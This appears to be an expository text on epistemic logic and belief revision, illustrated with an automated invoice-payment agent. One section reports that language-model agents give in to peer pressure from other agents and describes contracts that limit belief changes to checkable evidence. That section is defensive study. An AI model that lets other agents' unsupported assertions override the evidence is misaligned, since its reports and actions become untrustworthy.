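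### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984, the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. To define explicit belief, he replaced worlds with situations, which can leave a proposition open or support both its truth and its falsity. An agent explicitly believes φ if every situation it considers possible supports the truth of φ. It implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every ordinary world compatible with one of those situations.

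For the payment agent, we can include a situation that supports s and both the truth and falsity of r, but not d. A conditional is true when its "if" part is false, so this situation supports the rule. The agent now explicitly believes r, s and the rule without explicitly believing d. But this gives the wrong reason for its failure, because the agent was never confused about what invoice 212 charges for. Every situation that supports r and s separately also supports r ∧ s, so Levesque's agent always combines its explicit beliefs, which the payment agent failed to do.

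Kurt Konolige (1986) described belief using sentences and inference rules instead of worlds. His agent believes whatever it can derive from its stored sentences by its rules, which may be incomplete. If the payment agent's rules only combine sentences from the same record, it cannot derive d. The approach suits a conventional payment program because an engineer can read both the sentences and the rules from the code. However, the agent counts as believing everything its rules could ever produce, even a conclusion that takes a million steps to derive when the program stops after ten.

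Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern developed with Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, allows for limits on what an agent can work out. An agent knows φ if its algorithm returns "yes" when given φ. The algorithm may also return "no" or "?". Halpern and Pucella apply this to an eavesdropper who can split messages into parts and decrypt those for which he has the key, but cannot break the encryption. He knows the content of a message only if the algorithm can extract it with these steps. Using this definition requires knowing which algorithm the agent runs.

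### Awareness and impossible worlds

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985; full theory published in 1988) keeps the possible worlds but requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Each world w has a set A(w) of the formulas the agent is aware of there. The agent explicitly believes φ at w if φ is true in every accessible world and φ is in A(w). Leaving d out of A(w) gives the right result for the payment agent, which then does not explicitly believe d.

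Economists usually define an agent as aware of a formula if and only if it is aware of every basic proposition in it. This works for an agent that has never heard of duplicate invoices. But the payment agent believes a rule that mentions d, so under this definition it is aware of d and therefore believes d. To avoid this, A(w) has to include the rule and exclude d, and "aware of" then means something like "has worked out". The logic allows this but doesn't specify which formulas belong in A(w). Logicians are still extending the approach. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), for instance, presents a logic that can express everything Fagin and Halpern's can, and more.

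Another repair allows impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic can fail. The modeller lists the formulas that are true in each impossible world, and the agent still believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. If the payment agent considers possible even one world in which r, s and the rule are true but d is false, it does not believe d.

Halpern and Pucella find impossible worlds most natural for an agent that wonders about a mathematical question. Suppose Alice can't tell whether a large number n is prime. We want to describe her as considering two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it isn't, but one of these is impossible. An awareness structure can only leave the formula "n is prime" out of her awareness set. She then fails to know that n is prime because the formula is missing from that set, not because she considers it possible that n isn't prime.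 Impossible worlds also allow her degrees of belief to be incoherent, so her probabilities for "n is prime" and "n is not prime" need not add up to one.

It is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz once made a chess move without noticing that it allowed an easy checkmate. He asks what situation he had in mind, such as one in which his opponent's bishop couldn't move, but finds no answer plausible. He concludes that he had the information he needed but failed to access it.

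Halpern and Pucella review a proof that sets of sentences, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds can each represent any finite collection of beliefs. For awareness, the proof uses an agent that considers no world possible. Every formula is then trivially true in all accessible worlds, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent believes. Because any finite collection of beliefs is allowed, no general principle about belief remains valid. An auditor who learns that the agent believes r ∧ s can't infer that it believes r. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, an awareness structure can no longer represent contradictory beliefs, since they would all have to be true in that world. The impossible-worlds approach still can, because an impossible world can make them all true.

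### Neighbourhood semantics

Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently developed a more general semantics for □ that drops the accessibility relation. It assigns to each world w a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, called neighbourhoods. The agent believes φ at w if and only if the set of worlds where φ is true belongs to N(w).

For the payment agent, N(w) contains the set of worlds where r is true, the set where s is true and the set where the rule is true. It need not contain the set where d is true, so the agent need not believe d. The agent need not believe r ∧ s either, which is an improvement on Levesque's logic.

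But two formulas that are true in the same worlds correspond to the same set of worlds, so an agent that believes one also believes the other. Every mathematical truth is true in all possible worlds. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 4 therefore believes every theorem of mathematics, including those nobody has proved yet. Neighbourhood models can represent an agent that doesn't combine its beliefs, but not one that fails to recognise that two formulas are equivalent.

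### Computing the relation from a list of beliefs

All these constructions start from something the modeller has to supply, such as a relation or an awareness set. Since 2018 the logician Emiliano Lorini has developed a semantics that starts from a belief base, which is the list of formulas an agent has stored, and computes the relation from it. de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, define it as follows:

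- A state consists of a belief base for each agent and a record of which basic propositions are true.
- An agent explicitly believes α at a state if and only if α is in its belief base there.
- A state S′ is accessible from S if and only if every formula in the agent's belief base at S is true at S′.
- An agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every accessible state.

The payment agent's belief base contains r, s and (r ∧ s) → d. The three propositions r, s and d can be true or false in eight combinations. r rules out four of them, s rules out another two, and the rule (r ∧ s) → d rules out the case where r and s are true but d is false. d is true in the one combination that remains, so the agent implicitly believes d. It doesn't explicitly believe d, because d is not in its belief base. An auditor can report both facts without inferring explicit belief from implicit belief.

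The belief base corresponds to the agent's local state in an interpreted system, but there the actual state is always accessible, so the agent can only know truths. In Lorini's semantics, the actual state is accessible only if everything in the agent's belief base is true. A stale entry in the warehouse log therefore excludes the actual state and produces a false belief, which is the correct result. The agent may lack insight into its own beliefs. De Lima and colleagues note that this insight can be added by also requiring the agent's belief base to be the same at S′ as at S, which makes the relation transitive and Euclidean.

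Belief bases also keep the description short. In a card game such as Hanabi, four players may hold five cards each from a pack of fifty. A possible-worlds model of the game needs 5.5 × 10²³ states, one for each way of dealing the cards, which is far too many to write down. With belief bases, the modeller writes down only the actual state and, for each agent, the formulas that could appear on its list.

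De Lima and colleagues tested this on a story about children who have to tidy a room. Their program checked whether every child would rather have help than tidy up alone. It translates the question into one long logical formula instead of listing the states. On a laptop, the check took 0.07 seconds with one child (2¹⁸ states) and 5.67 seconds with sixty children (2¹⁰⁸⁰ states). This was a single, very regular example. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some inputs.

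In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song (2022) fill a gap in awareness logic by computing what an agent is aware of from its belief base instead of assuming it.

An agent with a belief base is still omniscient in its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the base. Its explicit beliefs have the opposite defect, because they need not include even their own simple consequences. An agent with r ∧ s on its list need not explicitly believe r. A program that works out whether an invoice is a duplicate each time someone asks, but never stores the answer, has no explicit belief about duplicates, even though it always answers correctly.

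Contradictions cause a more serious problem. Suppose somebody corrects the record of invoice 212 by adding ¬r to the list without deleting r. No state makes both true, so no state is accessible, and the agent implicitly believes every formula, including that every invoice it has handled is a duplicate. De Lima and colleagues permit such lists because their agents can add a formula without checking that it is consistent with the others.

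### Separate bodies of belief

People hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. No world fits all three beliefs, so every proposition follows from them, but Lewis didn't believe every proposition. He explained that his beliefs were fragmented into separate bodies, each consistent and each guiding him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in 1984, in which reasoning partly consists of bringing separate bodies of belief together.

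Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper formalizes what they call local reasoning. The agent is a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. It has several sets of possible worlds rather than one, and it believes φ if φ is true in every world of at least one set. It may therefore believe both r and ¬r without believing r ∧ ¬r. But it still believes everything that follows from what is true throughout any one set.

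Philosophers usually add that each body of belief is active only under certain conditions. For the payment agent, these conditions could be the tasks for which it loads each record. The rule about duplicates is in the agent's instructions, so it is available for every task.

| Task | Records loaded | Does the agent believe r? | Does it believe s? | Does it believe d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a new invoice | invoice file | yes | no | no |
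| Reconcile the bank statement | ledger | no | yes | no |
| Review the supplier's account | both | yes | yes | yes |

Dividing the agent's beliefs into fragments explains why the same agent pays the duplicate on Monday and reports it during a review on Thursday, even though it has received no new information. The other repairs can represent that the agent doesn't believe d, but they don't connect this with its task at the time. A modeller could let an awareness set vary with the task, but that would also divide the agent's beliefs into fragments. An auditor who accepts the table would ask which records the agent had loaded when it paid. The same question applies to agents built on language models, whose answers can change with context.

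Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue more generally that to explain what someone does, we must specify both the information they have and the conditions under which they can access it. One of their examples is a bank manager who correctly turns the dials of a safe every morning but may be unable to recite the combination over the telephone.

Dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't remove omniscience within each fragment. If one fragment contains the number n, the agent still believes whatever follows about its factors. Stalnaker answered that someone who doubts a theorem doesn't know what the sentence expresses, which is ignorance about language rather than mathematics. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) let the fragments change as the agent thinks. Each fragment is a set of degrees of belief that applies to a particular kind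 of choice. The only logical facts it contains are those obvious from within it, and others become available as the agent's attention shifts. The agent can also weigh whether something is worth thinking about next. On this theory, a rational agent must be competent at logic and should often work to unify its beliefs, but it need not be logically omniscient.

### Can fragmentation fit any behaviour?

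If the payment agent catches one duplicate and misses another, we can assign each decision to a different fragment. With enough fragments, we can do this for any sequence of decisions, including random ones. Norby's *Against fragmentation* argues that talk of fragments doesn't make theories of belief more accurate or more explanatory, because in the usual cases the fragments don't correspond to anything psychological. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, a chapter about people whose automatic reactions conflict with their stated views, presents a dilemma. If a belief is just a tendency to behave in certain ways, calling the beliefs fragmented only restates the conflict. If beliefs are representations stored in the mind, which of them the person can access explains the conflict, and the fragments add nothing.

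The second half of the dilemma is less damaging for a payment program than for a person, because an engineer can check which records each task loads. We can then use the table to make a testable prediction. If we load the ledger along with the invoice file and change nothing else, the agent should stop paying the duplicate. We couldn't make this prediction if we drew the boundaries between fragments only after seeing the agent's decisions.

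Suppose the agent has both records in front of it and still pays. A defender of fragmentation could divide its beliefs further, but a missing record would no longer justify the division. Schwarz (2004) raised the same difficulty for chess. A player who sees the position and knows the rules has enough information to work out the better move. If fragmentation were the only explanation for missing it, the player would have to be keeping the position and the rules apart, which seems false of someone who is looking at the board and moving the pieces legally. Schwarz still considers fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds. But some mistakes happen because the agent hasn't done the work of combining its information, and describing those requires an account of how it reasons, such as Konolige's rules or a knowledge algorithm.

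## How do beliefs and plans change when information arrives?

Loading a second record or getting a telephone call from the warehouse can change what the payment agent believes. A single accessibility relation can't represent this change, because it only specifies which worlds the agent considers possible at one moment. If the warehouse calls on Tuesday, the agent has one relation on Monday and another on Wednesday. A modeller who wrote down both would be assuming the effect of the call instead of deriving it. Dynamic epistemic logic derives the effect by treating a message as an operation that turns one possible-worlds model into another.

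### Public announcement

The simplest such operation is public announcement, which Jan Plaza studied in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes a public announcement as a true message that every agent hears and accepts without question. To announce φ, we delete every world where φ is false and leave the other worlds and the relation between them unchanged. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after φ is announced. If φ is false at a world, [φ!]ψ counts as true there, because nobody can truthfully announce φ.

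Before the payment agent receives the stale copy of the warehouse log, it considers w1 and w2 possible. The actual world is w2, where the goods did not arrive. The warehouse then announces ¬g, which deletes w1 and w3 and leaves only w2 accessible from w2. The agent now knows a and ¬g, and it holds the invoice for the right reason.

We can also work out the result without deleting anything, using equivalences such as this one:

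[φ!]Kψ ↔ (φ → K[φ!]ψ)

An agent will know ψ after φ is announced if and only if, provided φ is true, it already knows that ψ would be true after the announcement. Applying such equivalences repeatedly removes every announcement from a formula. The original possible-worlds model therefore already determines what the agent would learn from any announcement. Van Benthem and Smets suspect this may be too much to assume (*Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, 2015).

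An announcement can also make itself false. Suppose an auditor tells the agent, "The goods did not arrive, and you don't know it." This is true at w2 when the auditor sends it, but once the agent accepts it, the agent knows the goods did not arrive, so the second half becomes false. Logicians call this kind of statement a Moore sentence. An agent that stored the whole sentence as a lasting fact would have a false record of its own knowledge.

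Suppose instead that the agent has the stale copy and believes that the goods arrived. The only world accessible from w2 is w1. The warehouse again announces ¬g, which is true, and the announcement deletes w1. No world is then accessible from w2, so the agent believes every statement, including both ¬g and g. Under the rule "pay if you believe both a and g", it pays, even though the warehouse has just told it that the goods are missing.

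An announcement that contradicts something an agent believes deletes every world the agent considers possible. Deleting worlds preserves the reflexive, transitive and Euclidean conditions, but not seriality, which requires at least one such world to remain. A true announcement can't cause this problem for an S5 agent, because it never deletes the actual world and the agent always considers that world possible, but a KD45 agent may have already ruled the actual world out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can keep KD45 by allowing only announcements that are compatible with every agent's beliefs. But this excludes announcements that would correct an agent's mistaken beliefs.

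### Ranking worlds by plausibility

The deceived agent has nothing to fall back on because its relation leaves out w2 altogether. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed a remedy that keeps every world the agent's information doesn't exclude and ranks these worlds by plausibility. The ranking has to be transitive, the agent must be able to compare any two of the worlds, and every non-empty set of them must have at least one most plausible member. Three definitions follow:

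- The agent knows φ if φ is true in every world its information leaves open.
- It believes φ if φ is true in the most plausible of these worlds.
- It believes φ conditional on ψ if φ is true in the most plausible worlds where ψ is true.

The payment agent's information leaves w1 and w2 open, and the copy of the log makes w1 more plausible.

| World | a: approved | g: goods arrived | Rank before the call | Rank after the call |
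|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | 1 | deleted |
| w2 (actual) | true | false | 2 | 1 |

Before the call, the agent knows a, because a is true in both worlds, and it believes g, because g is true in w1. The announcement of ¬g deletes w1 and leaves w2 as the most plausible world. The agent still knows that the manager approved the invoice, but it now believes that the goods did not arrive, so it holds the payment.

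Anyone who knows the ranking can predict how the agent will respond to a correction, because the agent's conditional beliefs specify what it would believe if it received that correction. Someone still has to write the ranking by hand or learn it from data.

A true message can also lead an agent to give up a true belief. Van Benthem and Smets give an example with three worlds, which could be three accounts of a delivery. The agent thinks it most plausible that the northern courier brought the goods, less plausible that nobody did, and least plausible that the southern courier did. The southern courier actually brought them, so the agent is right that the goods arrived but wrong about who brought them. When the warehouse truthfully announces that the northern courier brought nothing, the agent wrongly concludes that the goods never came.

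Van Benthem and Smets distinguish safe belief, which requires φ to be true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. If φ is about the delivery itself and not about anyone's beliefs, no true announcement can remove a safe belief in it. Two payment agents may both correctly believe that the goods arrived, but if only one holds that belief safely, the other could lose it after another true message.

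### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem from the other direction in 1985. They set out conditions that any rational revision should satisfy, now known by their initials as the AGM postulates. Their theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set T of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. T + φ is what we get by adding φ to T and drawing all the consequences. T ∗ φ is the agent's belief set after it revises its beliefs to accept φ. Three ideas are central:

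- Success: φ is in T ∗ φ, so the agent accepts the new information.
- Consistency: T ∗ φ is consistent unless φ contradicts itself.
- Minimal change: the agent gives up no more than it has to. In particular, if φ does not contradict T, then T ∗ φ is the same as T + φ.

Deleting worlds from the deceived agent's original relation satisfies success, because the agent comes to believe ¬g, but it violates consistency. Using the plausibility ranking for the same announcement satisfies both, and the agent keeps its belief in a.

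The postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up when φ does contradict T. Suppose the agent believes that its copy of the log is current, and that if the copy is current, the goods arrived. When it learns that they did not arrive, it has to drop at least one of these beliefs, and a plausibility ranking determines which. If the agent considers a stale copy more plausible than an error in the current log, it concludes that its copy is stale. It should then also check the other deliveries it knows about only from that copy, which it would have no reason to do if it had concluded that a single entry was wrong.

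Even the idea of minimal change is disputed. In AGM theory, an agent revises its beliefs by first giving up ¬φ and then adding φ. A postulate for the first step, called recovery, requires that an agent that gives up a belief and later adds it back regain everything it believed before. Suppose the agent believes from the log that the goods arrived on Monday. If it stops believing that they arrived, it must also stop believing that they arrived on Monday. If it later accepts that they did arrive, recovery requires it to believe again that they arrived on Monday, even if it no longer trusts the log. According to van Benthem and Smets, recovery is the most controversial of the postulates for giving up beliefs.

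### Several messages in a row

Once the agent has deleted w1, it can't return to it, even if the warehouse clerk looked in the wrong bay and the goods had arrived after all. An agent that trusts the clerk without treating the call as certain can keep w1 and move it down the ranking. Van Benthem and Smets describe two ways to do this. A radical upgrade with φ places every world where φ is true above every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. A conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

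After a single message, both upgrades produce the same beliefs about the invoice, and both satisfy the AGM postulates, but they differ after a second message. Suppose the agent can't read the register today, so it relies on an email to tell it that the manager approved the invoice and on the copy of the log to tell it that the goods arrived. It trusts the log more, so it ranks the worlds where the goods arrived above those where they didn't. Within each group, it ranks the world where the manager approved the invoice higher. The warehouse then reports that the goods did not arrive, and later the manager's office reports that she refused the invoice.

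| | Ranking, most plausible first | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | w1, w3, w2, w4 | approved, goods arrived |
| After ¬g, conservative | w2, w1, w3, w4 | approved, goods did not arrive |
| then after ¬a, conservative | w3, w2, w1, w4 | refused, goods arrived |
| After ¬g, radical | w2, w4, w1, w3 | approved, goods did not arrive |
| then after ¬a, radical | w4, w3, w2, w1 | refused, goods did not arrive |

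With conservative upgrades, the agent goes back to believing that the goods arrived as soon as it hears that the manager refused the invoice, even though the refusal has nothing to do with the delivery. This happens because the first upgrade changed the ranking as little as possible, which left w3, where the goods arrived, above w4, where they did not. The standard objection to minimal change under repeated revision is that it can make the agent lose what it has just learned.

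The AGM postulates don't prevent this because they describe a step from one set of beliefs to another and don't specify a ranking for the next step. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for sequences of revisions. Radical upgrade avoids the problem in the invoice example, but it gives the latest message so much weight that the agent believes one email denying a delivery even after a hundred scans have confirmed it. Van Benthem and Smets raise the same concern about the success postulate, since it lets one new sentence override long experience.

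It also matters whether a message corrects an old belief or reports a change in the world. If the goods arrive on Thursday, the warehouse was still right to say on Tuesday that they hadn't arrived. An agent that treated Thursday's report as a correction would conclude that Tuesday's was wrong, and might distrust the warehouse after every late delivery. The logics described so far cover corrections.

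### A private message

Public announcement assumes that every agent hears the message. In 1998 Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced action models to describe messages that some agents miss. An action model lists the events that may be taking place and gives each one a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur. For each agent, it also has an accessibility relation between events, like the one between worlds in a possible-worlds model. An agent that isn't sure what was said considers more than one event possible.

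Suppose the payment agent works alongside an ordering agent that replaces missing goods. Both know that the manager approved the invoice, and neither knows whether the goods arrived, so both consider w1 and w2 possible. The warehouse now emails the payment agent that the goods are missing, and the ordering agent has no idea that anyone has sent anything. Two events are enough to describe this:

- In event e, the payment agent receives the message. Its precondition is ¬g.
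- In event n, nothing happens. It has no precondition.

Event e occurs. The payment agent considers only e possible when e occurs, and only n when n occurs. The ordering agent considers only n possible in both cases.

Product update combines the action model with the original possible-worlds model by pairing each world with every event whose precondition is true there. For each agent, one pair is accessible from another if and only if the first pair's world and event are accessible from the second pair's world and event, respectively. The update drops one of the four possible pairs, (w1, e), because the goods arrived in w1, so the warehouse could not have truthfully reported them missing there.

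| World after the message | g: goods arrived | Accessible for the payment agent | Accessible for the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w2, e), actual | false | (w2, e) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |
| (w1, n) | true | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |
| (w2, n) | false | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |

The payment agent now knows that the goods are missing. The ordering agent still doesn't know whether they arrived, and it falsely believes that the payment agent doesn't know either. It has ruled out the actual world because it missed a message, even though it read nothing false. The update has increased the number of worlds from two to three, whereas a public announcement can never add any.

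The ordering agent now has the problem that the deceived payment agent had earlier. If the payment agent announces, "I know whether the goods arrived," the announcement deletes both worlds that the ordering agent considers possible, and the ordering agent then believes everything. Baltag and Smets solved this by ranking events as well as worlds. The ordering agent then considers it most plausible that nothing happened, but still considers it possible that the warehouse reported the goods present or missing. After the payment agent's announcement, it concludes that the warehouse made a report, but it still doesn't know whether the goods arrived.

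The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a rule in which the agent's new ranking of worlds depends first on how plausible it considers the events. If the agent considers one event strictly more plausible than another, it prefers the worlds that result from the more plausible event. Otherwise it keeps its old ranking of the worlds. Radical upgrade is a special case with two events, the announcement of φ and the less plausible announcement of ¬φ. This rule can represent many ways of revising beliefs, but the modeller still has to choose among them by ranking the events. The descriptions can also become very large, since a conservative upgrade for n agents needs 2ⁿ events, or more than a million for twenty agents.

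### From a revised belief to a revised plan

None of these operations changes the agent's intentions. Suppose the payment agent decides on Monday to pay on Friday because it believes the goods have arrived, and on Tuesday the warehouse reports that they have not. The agent can still make the payment, so under either Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal or Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy, it would keep its intention and pay on Friday, even though it now correctly believes the goods have not arrived.

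To prevent this, the agent has to store the reason for each intention along with the intention itself. Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitments allow this, but they only permit the agent to give up its goal when the reason fails. A payment agent needs a rule that requires it to do so. Such a rule could work as follows:

1. The agent first revises its beliefs about the facts, without treating its plans as evidence.
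2. It drops every intention whose reason it no longer believes, or which it now believes impossible.
3. It drops the steps that served only those intentions, such as logging in to the bank, and the predictions that depended on them, such as that the supplier will have the money by the weekend.
4. It checks that the remaining intentions are still jointly possible and looks for new ones.

The facts have to come first, or the agent could become like the blindly committed one, which can't accept that the bank has closed the account. The last step can also make other plans possible. Suppose the agent can't afford to pay both invoices. If the missing goods belong to invoice A, dropping that payment leaves enough money for invoice B.

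If the warehouse calls on Saturday, the agent has already paid, so it has no intention left to drop. It has to form a new one, such as asking the supplier for a refund. To do that, it needs to have recorded which beliefs its past payments relied on, as well as the reasons for its current plans.

### Fixing the admissible evidence in advance

The success postulate is reasonable only if the agent can trust what it is told. An agent built on a language model may receive a signed delivery record and another agent's unsupported opinion in the same context. Studies have also found that language models give in to pressure from other agents. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes deciding in advance which evidence may change such an agent's recorded beliefs, and how.

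A contract lists conditions, each paired with a rule for updating the agent's beliefs, along with an order of priority in case several conditions hold and a fallback for when none does. The conditions require at least one valid evidence token, which is a record that a program can check, such as the signed output of a tool or a retrieved passage. In the standard version, a separate program called a router stores the agent's beliefs as probabilities over a fixed list of hypotheses. The router checks the tokens, calculates the new probabilities and records which condition and tokens justified the change. If the agent did the calculation instead, it could present a valid token and then report any belief.

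The numbers in Alqithami's example about a news claim can also be applied to the invoice. At first, the router gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the goods arrived. Another agent writes that everyone agrees they did not, but supplies no token. The fallback moves the probability a tenth of the way towards one half, to 0.59. Then a valid warehouse record contradicting the delivery arrives. The contract's rule for such records divides the odds by four, which gives 0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41), or about 0.265. The router now gives the higher probability to the hypothesis that the goods are missing, and its log shows which record caused the change.

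The main theorems concern messages without valid tokens. If the fallback never changes which hypothesis is most probable and never increases the highest probability, then no sequence of such messages can do either, however many agents agree. Alqithami also proves conversely that any protocol with this protection must have such a fallback wherever a message without tokens can reach it. Another theorem shows that if a contract makes an agent's beliefs depend only on the set of tokens it has admitted, two runs with the same admitted tokens end in the same beliefs, regardless of the wording or order of the messages. The proofs are short and follow closely from the definitions, and Alqithami calls the results about what a protocol must contain intentionally elementary.

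Under the theorems, empty messages can't reverse a belief by themselves, but they can reduce the evidence needed to reverse it. Suppose the router gives the delivery a probability of 0.9. One contradicting record would lower this to about 0.69, so the router would still favour the delivery. But if ten empty messages arrive first, the fallback lowers the probability to about 0.64, and the same record then lowers it to about 0.31. A fallback that leaves the probabilities unchanged avoids this and still satisfies the conditions of the theorems.

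Alqithami tested the contracts in simulations and on two sets of questions. On KAIROS, a benchmark for peer pressure among language models, the router kept its answers on 3,000 rows when there were no valid tokens. The theorems already guarantee this result, so it mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The router also keeps wrong answers as firmly as right ones. The second test used 200 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset and allowed evidence to change the answers.

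| Method | Accuracy on 200 SciFact claims |
|---|---|
| Baseline labelled RAW | 49.0% |
| Contract | 53.0% |
| Clean retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the language model retrieved passages | 61.5% |

The contract improved 20 answers and worsened 12, and Alqithami calls its advantage over the baseline statistically inconclusive. Retrieval alone did better, so this test gives no reason to expect the contract to make answers more accurate. The contract's benefit is that it records why each belief changed.

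A contract also depends on its test for valid evidence. The stale copy of the warehouse log might carry a genuine signature, and the router would then accept it as evidence that the goods arrived. Alqithami recommends also checking a token's age and the case it belongs to, which would stop the payment agent from relying on an old copy. A genuine, recent token can still have the wrong label, for example if a program misjudges whether a passage supports a claim. Requiring several such judgements helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same cases, and contracts were vulnerable to this in the simulations.

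The router controls the probabilities it stores and the answers it accepts, but it doesn't directly control the language model's reasoning. An unsupported message that the router ignores may still be in the model's context when the model selects its next action.

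## What changes when there are several agents?

When one agent writes to another, the receiver can learn about both the invoice and the sender's beliefs. We represent beliefs about beliefs by giving each agent its own accessibility relation over the same set of worlds, as we did for the private email about the missing goods.

Suppose two agents now share invoice checking. The register agent reads the approval register but can't see the warehouse, and the warehouse agent sees the goods but can't read the register. Payment is due only if the manager approved the invoice and the goods arrived (a ∧ g). This time both are true, so the actual world is w1.

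| World | a: approved | g: goods arrived | Register agent does not rule out | Warehouse agent does not rule out | Neither agent rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | true | w1, w2 | w1, w3 | w1 |
| w2 | true | false | w1, w2 | w2, w4 | w2 |
| w3 | false | true | w3, w4 | w1, w3 | w3 |
| w4 | false | false | w3, w4 | w2, w4 | w4 |

K_R stands for what the register agent knows, and K_W for what the warehouse agent knows. At w1, K_R a and K_W g are true, but neither agent knows a ∧ g. We can also nest the operators. K_W K_R a is false at w1, because the warehouse agent considers w3 possible, and there the register agent doesn't know a. But in every world the register agent knows whether the manager approved the invoice, so K_W(K_R a ∨ K_R ¬a) is true, and the warehouse agent knows to ask the register agent.

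### What the pair knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several things that "the group knows φ" can mean:

- Distributed knowledge, D φ: φ is true in every world that no member can rule out. We find these worlds by intersecting the members' relations.
- Someone knows, S φ: at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone knows, E φ: every member knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on for higher powers.
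- Common knowledge, C φ: Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and every further level are all true. Equivalently, φ is true in every world we can reach from the actual one by a chain of steps of any length, following any member's relation at each step.

If agents can only know truths, each of these implies the ones above it. At w1 the only world that neither agent rules out is w1 itself, so the pair has distributed knowledge that payment is due, but neither agent knows it. The register agent's record shows that it knew about the approval and nothing about the goods, and the warehouse agent's record shows the reverse. If the supplier complains that nobody paid, an auditor could question each agent in turn and correctly conclude that neither knew the payment was due. Neither agent had told the other what it knew. The single agent that kept its invoice file and its ledger apart had the same problem within its own records.

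One message is enough to change this. If the register agent tells the warehouse agent that the manager approved the invoice, the warehouse agent knows a ∧ g and can pay. Halpern and Moses call this fact discovery. Their example is detecting a deadlock, where each part of a computer system is waiting for another and no part can discover this by itself.

Combining agents' beliefs can produce a contradiction, even if each agent's own beliefs are consistent. Suppose the goods are missing. The register agent has heard this from the manager, but the warehouse agent believes they arrived because it is relying on a stale log. The register agent considers only w2 possible, and the warehouse agent considers only w1 and w3 possible. No world is in both sets, so together they would believe every statement, including contradictory ones. This can't happen with knowledge, because the actual world is in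 every agent's set. Before an auditor combines several agents' beliefs, someone has to decide which of the conflicting ones to give up.

Common knowledge is much harder to get. From w1, the register agent's relation leads to w2, and the warehouse agent's relation leads from there to w4. The world w3 is one step from w1, so chains of these relations reach all four worlds. Before the agents exchange any messages, they have common knowledge only of what is true in all four worlds, such as that the register agent knows whether the manager approved the invoice.

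### Why an announcement can inform people who already know

A puzzle about muddy children shows that the levels between "everyone knows" and common knowledge can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second time.

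Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but the father's statement was still necessary. When Bob says no, Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded that he was the muddy one. This reasoning requires her to know that Bob knows at least one child is muddy. Before the announcement she didn't know that, because she might have been clean, in which case Bob would have seen nobody muddy. With k muddy children, they need k levels of "everyone knows" (Eᵏ) but start with only k−1 (Eᵏ⁻¹). Telling each child separately in secret would not have helped.

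*Common knowledge revisited* raises the worry that the definition requires the children to learn infinitely many facts when their father speaks. Halpern and Moses answer it by describing common knowledge as a single state in which everyone knows φ and knows that the group is in this state. In symbols, Cφ is equivalent to E(φ ∧ Cφ). A child who sees the others listening can reach this state in one step, without going through the levels one by one.

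### The coordinated attack

An agent that sends a message can't see whether it was received. Halpern and Moses use a problem from Jim Gray (1978) to show the consequences. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured.

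General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn. It arrives, but A doesn't know this, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one, and it also arrives. B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B needs A to confirm receiving it. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and the sender of the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

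No number of messages is enough. Suppose that k messages were not enough but k + 1 were. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the protocol guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Zero messages are not enough, because B hasn't heard of the plan. The generals therefore never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

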